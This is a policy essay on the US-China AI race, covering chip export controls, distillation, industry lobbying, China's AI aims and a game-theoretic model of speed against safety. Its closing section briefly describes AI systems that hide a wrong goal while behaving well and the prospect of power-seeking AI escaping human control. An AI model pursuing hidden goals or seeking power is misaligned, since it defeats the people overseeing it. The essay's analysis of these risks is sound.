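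Guthrie and Lieu therefore accept the premise without accepting Trump's conclusion that AI needs hardly any rules. A kill switch costs a developer little time unless someone has to use it. The worry about China is a reason to avoid rules that cost months, and much less of a reason to avoid rules that cost days. (Whether China would refuse to slow down under an agreement is a separate question.)

### Sell the chips or withhold them

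In *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration proposed exporting the full American AI "technology stack" to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, so that those countries would not turn to Chinese suppliers. To deny compute to adversaries, it also proposed checking the location of advanced chips after sale and extending export controls to more of the parts inside chip-making machines. In a 2025 commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Janet Egan saw a shift from mainly restricting American AI technology to promoting it abroad.

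Selling to allies and refusing China is a consistent policy, but the Trump administration has changed course on sales to China. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with Biden's controls. The administration blocked its sale anyway, then decided in July 2025, the same month as the plan, to allow it again. Personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed Trump's mind, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200.

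Huang and David Sacks argue that America is better off if China depends on American chips. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to invest in Huawei's alternatives. On this view, every sale strengthens America's hold on the market and slows the growth of a Chinese rival.

Supporters of export controls point to China's shortage of chips. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls compute China's main choke point in the race. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that in 2026 the United States will produce advanced chips equivalent to about 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300, while Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 per cent as much. If the estimate is roughly right, American sales would add a lot to China's supply.

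These two arguments disagree about what a Chinese company would do with its chip budget if it could not buy from Nvidia. American sales to China hold Huawei back only if they replace purchases from Huawei. But the leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly complained of too few chips, and a company short of chips will buy what Huawei can make as well as what Nvidia may sell. For the next few years, American sales would mostly add to China's compute. The dependence argument is stronger over a longer period, because a country that expects to lose its supplier will pay a lot to build its own. However, China has had that reason to build its own since the first controls in October 2022, and American policy on a single chip changed direction twice in 2025, so Chinese planners would be foolish to rely on it now.

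By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. Even if each of the 880,000 chips had only a quarter of a B300's computing power, together they would exceed the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. None had been shipped by May, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China, so the looser policy has had less effect than the approvals suggest.

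Congress was already moving in the other direction, towards tighter controls. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that the Republican chairman John Moolenaar called chip smuggling a "pervasive threat" at an April hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced several bills to tighten controls.

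The administration tightened its own rules in the same month. Export controls had restricted where companies could ship a chip, but a Chinese developer could rent time on the same chip in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November, which took effect on 19 November. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies on security grounds. Members of Congress want to go further in the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have supported adding chip restrictions to the bill.

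Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The small gap between the two countries' models supports this. But controls can still be useful if they limit how many copies of a model China can run, or if the gap would be much smaller without them. The case for them is weaker if the goal is to keep China from having advanced AI at all.

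### Copying in both directions

Distillation is a way around the chip controls because it lets a developer reach a given level with less compute. The FBI and two other security agencies therefore treated it as a national security matter in a September 2026 advisory. Their accusation was about industrial copying, since distillation itself is an ordinary technique that many developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products, so Chinese developers who do this are breaking a contract. Whether it is also theft is harder to settle, especially as the American companies themselves trained on other people's writing.

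On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. They called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work. They also wanted the United States to build up its own open models. The administration had similarly argued in *America's AI Action Plan* that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards.

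The recommendation shows how the meaning of "winning" can shift. If the aim is for the world to run on American technology, an American firm choosing a Chinese model counts as a defeat, even if the model is safe and saves the firm money. If the aim is security, the government should care mainly about what companies use the models for, because a Chinese model that sorts a restaurant's orders is much less worrying than one that helps run a power station. Bans would also benefit American developers of closed models, who compete with the free Chinese ones.

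### Power, land and copyrighted text

The second part of *America's AI Action Plan* concerns the buildings and electricity that AI needs. The administration argued that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built up its grid quickly. It recommended exempting some data-centre projects from the usual environmental reviews, offering them federal land and keeping open power plants that would otherwise close early. At the launch, Trump announced an order to speed up permits and promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", TIME reported.

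An American shortage of electricity could be a real obstacle, but it is a weaker sign of Chinese strength than the comparison between the two countries implies. China has plenty of power but too few chips, as Qian pointed out, while American companies have the chips but need more electricity to run them. That would be a reason to build more power supply even without competition from China. The comparison adds urgency and makes local objections look like a threat to the nation. People who live near data centres complain of higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland and water, and many communities have tried to block the centres.

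Copyright is a clearer case of a company using the China argument to ask for a favour. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright, and writers and publishers want payment. According to Transformer, the comments OpenAI sent while the administration was preparing its plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including one to roll back copyright restrictions on AI training. The final plan did not directly address copyright, but Trump did when he presented it. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues, in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, report him saying that a company can't be expected to pay for every article and book, and that "China's not doing it".

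Trump argues that because China does not bear a certain burden, Americans should not have to bear it either. The same reasoning would work against almost any protection that China lacks. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar argument in 2018, when he told the Senate that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors with different rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that opponents of privacy and competition rules also invoke the race. This reasoning is dangerous for anyone who wants to defend a free society, because the protections that China lacks are a large part of what they would be defending.

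### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

Transformer's investigation draws on a paper that its reporter wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They trace the argument from 2017 onward in advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and submissions to government, and compare what companies said with the policies and contracts they sought.

US companies have used the China argument to seek government money and oppose regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a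 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy, started an investment fund soon afterwards. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy companies, chips and data centres.

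The two parties' versions of the argument matched different groups of advisers. Biden's officials wanted to contain China because they believed the first country to reach AGI might gain a permanent advantage. Several came from research centres with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Trump's advisers came mostly from the circle around Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Several doubted that AGI was near and defined victory as selling American technology everywhere. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, which makes Transformer's criticism of the foundation's network more credible.

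The pattern shows that people with an interest in a policy had access to the officials who chose it, but not that access changed anyone's mind, because a president can also appoint people who already agree with him. Measures of lobbying have a similar limit. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and up nearly 170 per cent in three years. Some of them worked for companies that wanted stricter rules, and the totals don't show how many mentioned China. According to The University Network's *Study*, researchers who catalogued the industry's methods found that its most common message was that "regulation stifles innovation". The China argument is a version of that older complaint, and the existence of a rival makes it more persuasive.

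None of this makes the argument false, any more than Anthropic's interest in export controls did. Someone who rejected every self-interested claim about chips would have to reject Nvidia's case along with Anthropic's. Trump and his allies also attack the motives of people who want to slow down. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks called Amodei's September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to use rules to keep out newer rivals, and said AI companies want protection from lawsuits. He may be right about the motive, but that has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

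A speaker's own interest matters more when the public has to take their word, as with Altman's claim about a secret Chinese project and the trade group's estimate of $600 billion. It matters less for Huawei's output or the licences the Commerce Department has granted, because outsiders can check those.

### Does dropping rules make the country safer?

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives the fullest argument against using China as a reason to deregulate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He sees the ten-year ban on state AI laws as the high point of this belief, since the ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but argues that dropping rules would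 solve them only if three assumptions hold, all of which he thinks are false: that the lead a country gains will last, that the rules slow companies down significantly, and that the added speed improves security more than the lost oversight harms it.

Abiri argues against a lasting lead by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small gap in scores can still take months to close. A lead can also matter if the leader keeps renewing it, even though no single model stays ahead for long. But the speed of copying supports Abiri in another way. If China gets each new capability within months, America gains only those months by skipping a safeguard, while the danger it was meant to prevent may last much longer.

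His second claim is that good rules often help companies. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty about who is liable for harm, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD rather than destroying the car industry. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules, which generally have small effects on a country's competitiveness. But a car maker may have years to meet a new standard, while an AI company can lose its place in a few months. His claim is convincing for duties such as publishing a safety plan, but much less so for a compulsory pause.

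Abiri's third claim concerns the dangers of AI, which he expects to include cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term. Later he expects models that could help a modestly funded group make a biological weapon, and eventually AI that its makers cannot control. Removing oversight makes each of these more likely, and no victory over China would undo the damage. American rules can achieve only so much alone, because they don't bind Chinese companies, whose open-weight models could give a terrorist the same help. But they still matter, because the newest capabilities usually appear first in American models. The administration acknowledged this in *America's AI Action Plan*, which described the risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries would have later.

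Abiri concludes that the only way to win the race is not to take part. His evidence supports the more modest claim that a government could try to keep a lead and still require safety measures that cost companies little, as Guthrie and Lieu propose. His argument is strongest against people who cite China to reject rules without asking how much each rule would delay companies, and weakest against those who oppose a unilateral pause. How much US rules would help Chinese companies also depends on the rules China imposes on them.

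### What the public thinks

Americans are uneasy about AI. An NBC News poll found that 70 per cent were more concerned than excited about it, according to Mundo Now's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll after the November elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won both chambers, although many other things also influence elections.

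These results are bad news for a president who has promised not to slow AI development, but they don't show whether Americans would accept a smaller lead over China in return for more safety. A question about whether people are concerned or excited about AI doesn't mention a rival or a trade-off. People can be worried about AI and still prefer that Americans build it first, and voters who thought about data centres on election day may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

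## Is China running the same race?

Most of these policies are based on the claims that China is trying to reach superhuman AI before the United States does and that American rules would help it get there first. The small gap between the two countries' best models proves neither claim, because a company can trail the leader by a few months without anyone in its government planning to overtake.

### What Beijing says it wants

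The best-known argument that the race is a fiction comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has also traced how American companies spread the idea of a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he wrote that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world for good was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

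This claim is narrower than the title of Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper suggests. He denies that Beijing is acting on the idea that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, not that China competes in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) even quotes him as finding the idea itself plausible.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke set out the evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. By their account, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think current methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state project to build it. They think the race to AGI is between American companies.

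China's main AI policy is AI Plus, a programme the State Council published in August 2025. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. It covers industry, logistics, medicine, education and government. These targets are for how widely people use AI, so a factory could help meet them with a small, cheap model that checks parts for defects. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts the economic goals for 2030 at an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of extra value in other industries. China's leaders also want robots to replace retiring workers, because the population is shrinking and ageing.

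Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). He sees them competing instead on efficient models, widespread use, and AI in physical products such as cars and robots. One Chinese company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

The AI Plus programme could bring about part of what Amodei fears even without a race to superintelligence. Chinese officials want AI that they can "monitor and steer at every level of their economy", according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A government that wants to watch its citizens needs AI in cameras, phones and offices more than it needs a superhuman model.

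### Signs of a larger ambition

Xi Jinping has wanted China to lead in AI since at least 2018, when he called on the country to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. That speech came four years before ChatGPT, and leading in core technologies is a different goal from building superhuman AI.

The state has also spent heavily. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. But private investors in the United States put in $285 billion in 2025 alone, more than the estimated total from the Chinese funds over those 24 years.

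How the government divides its money is more informative. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that by July 2025 it had spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the chip industry, and had recently set aside $8.5 billion for young AI companies. Chan compares China's drive to become self-sufficient in chips to the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. Beijing evidently runs crash programmes for technology it considers vital, and it chose to run one for chips. However, it would also need chips first if it ever decided to race to AGI.

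Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. In February 2026 Xi visited a technology park outside Beijing that exhibits chips designed for nuclear missiles. Military purchases show that the army wants better weapons, but these need far less than superhuman AI. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in 2025 that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the army. This is probably too strong, since the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company and Beijing can require any company to cooperate with the army.

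The best evidence that someone in China is racing comes from the companies. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, and that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, plans to spend the money from a stock-market listing on the same goal. In November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that replacing the great majority of them could be the measure of the AI revolution's success.

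Some Chinese AI companies also talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea "very plain". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. Chinese founders have a reason to sound ambitious when they are hiring staff and selling shares, but American founders have the same reason, and few people doubt that OpenAI is pursuing its stated goals.

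Chinese officials have become more interested too. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. Two months earlier, a senior official had described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Mint found that the people building and regulating China's leading models had no intention of slowing down while America refined its own. Most of the case against a race predates these developments. Rendall and colleagues published in October 2026, but they judge China's aims mainly from work done in 2025. They also cite an NBC report from that year that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

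### What outsiders cannot see

Rendall and colleagues write that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, but they add the qualifier "at any rate in public". Outsiders can read speeches, budgets and company announcements, but they can't attend Politburo meetings, and they don't know which models Chinese companies keep private or what the army is training.

A secret Chinese project to build AGI would be difficult to hide for long because it would need enormous numbers of chips, and China's largest companies already complain in public that they can't get enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of such a project eight years after Sam Altman claimed that China had one.

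But China's plans can change quickly. The State Council issued its first national AI plan just over a year after AlphaGo's victory. Triolo fears that American talk of a race and chip controls will become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Something similar has already happened with chips. According to Chan, the restrictions on Huawei in Trump's first term, followed by the controls of October 2022, led Chinese policymakers to make self-sufficiency in chips their top priority.

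There is therefore little public evidence that the party-state is rushing to build superintelligence to rule the world. There is good evidence that China wants to be among the leaders in AI, will use it for its army and police, and has several companies that openly pursue AGI. The defence argument depends only on this weaker claim. If Alibaba or Moonshot built something like Amodei's "powerful AI" a few months after an American company did, the party-state could use it even if Xi had never made it a target.

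If China's government is racing to build the most advanced AI, it would exploit any American pause. A government mainly interested in using AI in factories and hospitals might accept limits, although its companies would still want to catch up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Alvin Graylin of Stanford calls the belief that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". Trump and many members of Congress are equally sure that China wouldn't slow down. The United States has never slowed down, so nobody has tested either belief.

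### What a testing rule would cost in weeks

Trump's order against state AI laws included no estimate of how much such laws would reduce the US lead, but we can work through an example.

The American lead in released models is three to seven months. A law requiring 30 days of outside testing before a company could release a frontier model would use up between a seventh and a third of that lead.

If every American model came out 30 days late, the lead would shrink by 30 days once, rather than with each release. Researchers could also begin the next model while testers examined the current one, so the lead in unreleased models might hardly change. Chinese companies test their models too. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, so the difference would be nearer two weeks than four.

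A rule that restricted work inside the laboratory could set a company back much more. Suppose that a company could not use a new model in its own research until testers had finished, that this took 60 days, and that the company trained two such models a year. If its research stopped completely during each wait, it would lose 120 days a year. A Chinese rival that kept up its pace would close a three-month gap in about nine months and a seven-month gap in about 21. The 120 days is an upper limit, because staff could keep working with the older model. But the loss would grow as AI did more of the research, and unlike a delay before release, it would recur with every model.

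Congress has not come close to passing such a rule. The state laws that Trump wants to override mostly require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or test for discrimination. None of these requirements would obviously delay research by even a week.

### Whether the follower would slow down too

These sums assume that China would carry on at the same speed, which it might not. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes an argument that, like ChinaTalk's cyclist comparison, ties China's speed to America's. In this argument, the United States is a speedboat towing China on water skis, so if the boat slows down, the skier does too. If half of China's progress came from following the United States, for instance, a 30-day American delay would also delay China by 15 days, and the American lead would shrink by only 15 days.

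Unlike a water skier, who can't climb the rope, a laboratory that is six months behind can catch up by learning from six months of American ideas and model outputs. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones could keep learning from what was already public, and would slow down only as they caught up and had little left to copy. A long American pause would therefore shrink the lead even if China depended heavily on the United States. It would not necessarily put China ahead, because Chinese companies would then have to make the next advances themselves.

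It therefore matters how much China depends on US models, and the fullest evidence on distillation comes from Reuters. In November 2026 it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, as reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because the answer to a single expensive query can be reused. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

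Reuters found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Officials encourage it, although Reuters found no instruction to distil American models specifically in the government documents it reviewed. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy package for manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for factories. This fits AI Plus, since a small model that does one job well is more useful on a production line than a large general-purpose one.

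People who know the subject disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters gave no measurement from either side. Washington's view also supports its case for restrictions, and Chinese developers would naturally prefer credit for their own work.

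Chan's evidence supports the second view. He wants the United States to stop the large distillation campaigns, but he told the committee that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese companies have made real advances of their own. One is DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves compute by having a model compare each word in a long text with only some of the others. Z.ai has since adopted it. Chinese laboratories put more effort into saving compute than American laboratories do because they have fewer chips.

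Dependence on chips is harder to escape. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that Chinese companies rely on distillation because they have so little compute. ChinaTechNews puts their compute at about a tenth of America's. Colin Kahl gave a less extreme estimate in a November 2025 interview, saying that the United States or its companies ran about 75 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 15 per cent. That interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), rates the best Chinese-made chips as 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022.

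Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries, which the Commerce Department's November rule is supposed to prevent. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access completely. Moonshot has an obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from American rules, but even if the true delay were a third as long, it would be about two months, twice the delay from a 30-day testing rule. Officials can do much more to protect the lead by enforcing chip rules than by removing safety rules.

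### Whether China could catch up alone

China has already escaped one form of dependence, its reliance on American AI models. In November 2023 a Chinese start-up, 01.AI, topped a leaderboard for open AI systems with a model that used some of Meta's technology. In early 2024 The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American systems and were at least a year behind. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access from China. Chinese programmers mostly switched to Meta's free models, Tobin writes, and within a year DeepSeek and Alibaba had open models among the best in the world. The head of Airbnb has since said that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

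Chips will take longer. Chinese-made chips accounted for 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Part of that change reflects the American ban on selling better chips to China. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, according to Chan. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's output will equal at most 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. These figures can both be right if each Huawei chip has at most about a fifth of the computing power of a B300.

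The main obstacle is manufacturing. American-led export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The factories use older machines instead, which waste more chips and raise the cost of each one. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an advanced machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Even so, China's chip makers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Chan concludes that export controls can slow China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it.

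Other estimates of how much time the United States can gain are also modest. *America should not imprison frontier AI* (The Economist, July 2026) estimated that a shortage of chips and the crackdown on distillation would delay China in catching up with Anthropic's Mythos by "months, or a year at most". Triolo notes that some supporters of export controls now think the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage, and he expects China's own chip industry to have advanced a great deal by then.

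On these numbers, a few weeks of testing before release would use up less than half of the American lead, and China's dependence on American models would reduce the loss. So not every American rule would hand China the lead. But if the United States alone stopped developing AI for six months or more, Chinese companies could probably catch up in released models, and rules that delayed research inside the laboratories might have the same effect more slowly. Whether China then went ahead would depend on its chips. It would probably struggle to do so in 2026 but might not in the early 2030s, so a pause that is safe now could be riskier later.

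## Does racing make both sides less careful?

A country that pauses alone gives up part of its lead. But continuing to race can harm both countries, because competitors who fear being overtaken are tempted to skip safety work.

The temptation grows out of the security dilemma, in which each side takes the other's defences for preparations to attack, even if neither wants a war. The dilemma is mild when each state can see what the other has built and tell whether it is for defence, but both are hard with AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as inspectors count missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, so its owner's intentions are hard to judge too. Each government has to guess, and the cautious guess is that the other side is strong and hostile. An AI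 race may lead to war, as any arms race may, but the builders may also lose control of what they have built, and the chance of that depends on how careful they were.

### A model of speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this trade-off. In the model, teams, which could be companies or countries, each try to build the first powerful AI.

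Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took. A team that cuts *s* from 1 to 0.5 therefore gains 0.5 on its rivals but, if it wins, runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

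A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The most capable team always wins, but the runner-up determines how safely. If the lead is the difference between their capabilities, then

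leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

When the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.25, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. It would then have almost a 60 per cent chance of a success worth 1, so overtaking is worth about 0.6. Letting the leader win gives it an 80 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.75, which is also worth 0.6, so it doesn't try to overtake. Any safety level above 0.8 would give the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.9, for example, the runner-up could win with just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it, compared with 0.675 for losing.

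With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The runner-up now sees no value in the leader's success and would drop every precaution for a chance to win, so the leader has to give up most of its own precautions to stay ahead.

The same formula gives these risks of disaster for other leads and enmities:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
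|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

### What each camp can take from it

People who want a long American lead and people who want better relations with China can both find support throughout the table. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent, and halving enmity instead has exactly the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

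The model treats the lead and enmity as independent, but they may not be. If the United States doubled its lead by methods that also doubled China's enmity, the risk would not change. If its lead doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity quadrupled from 0.25 to 1, the risk would triple from 20 to 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, meaning how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be, but the leader's level of safety depends only on the runner-up's enmity. So if the United States leads, the worse Beijing thinks an American victory would be, the less cautious the United States can be. Talk of "global dominance" probably makes an American victory look worse to Beijing. Amodei's suggestion that China should share in the medical benefits of AI would make it look better, if Beijing believed the offer.

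The definition of enmity also implies that the more alike the two possible winners would be, the less risk is worth running to win, although Armstrong and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Suppose that China would win with a safety of 0.9 if the United States held back. An American with an enmity of 1 should accept almost any risk of disaster to prevent that. With an enmity of 0.5, China's victory is worth 0.45, so the most risk worth accepting is 55 per cent. With an enmity of 0.1, it is 19 per cent. If an American fears a Chinese victory because of how the party-state treats citizens and companies, each similar practice that Washington adopts is a reason to accept less risk for an American victory. This reason would not matter to someone who simply wants America to come first.

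Counterintuitively, knowing more about capabilities tends to make the race in the model more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, or if both know both. A team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. At an enmity of 0.25, the risk is 0 per cent with no knowledge, 47 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent if both know both, so full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge there. More competitors usually raise the risk too. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, it is 83 per cent. The real race has at least five strong companies, and the American ones compete with each other as well as with China.

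None of this is evidence about how real companies behave. A lead of 0.2 means a fifth of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution, and nobody knows how to convert China's lag of three to seven months into that unit. The model also assumes a single winner takes everything and safety work only slows a team down. In practice, a company whose AI misbehaves may lose customers, so some precautions pay for themselves.

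Companies have not dropped all their precautions. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing. But Representative Guthrie argued against a pause because "China's not going to stop", which is how the leader reasons in the model. Fear of a rival is already affecting what American politicians will ask of companies, even if it has not yet made the companies reckless.

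### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: the rival may win, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of the AI. The United States is not guaranteed to win, and by insisting on a race it might push China into one that the Chinese government does not yet appear to be running.

A war could start in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear state that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Since neither side can measure the other's AI well, both might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had disabled some of its defences.

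A state might also attack before its rival's advantage became decisive, though Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over data centres that seem harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

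The political scientist James Fearon is less worried about nuclear forces, arguing that states could protect them with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack. Their reply is convincing because governments act on what they believe about a rival's weapons.

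The danger of losing control comes from how developers train AI. They reward a system for what it does but mostly cannot tell why it does it, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well until its circumstances change. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time and money for solving this problem. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work on it together. If several countries or companies are close to superintelligence, the least careful of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

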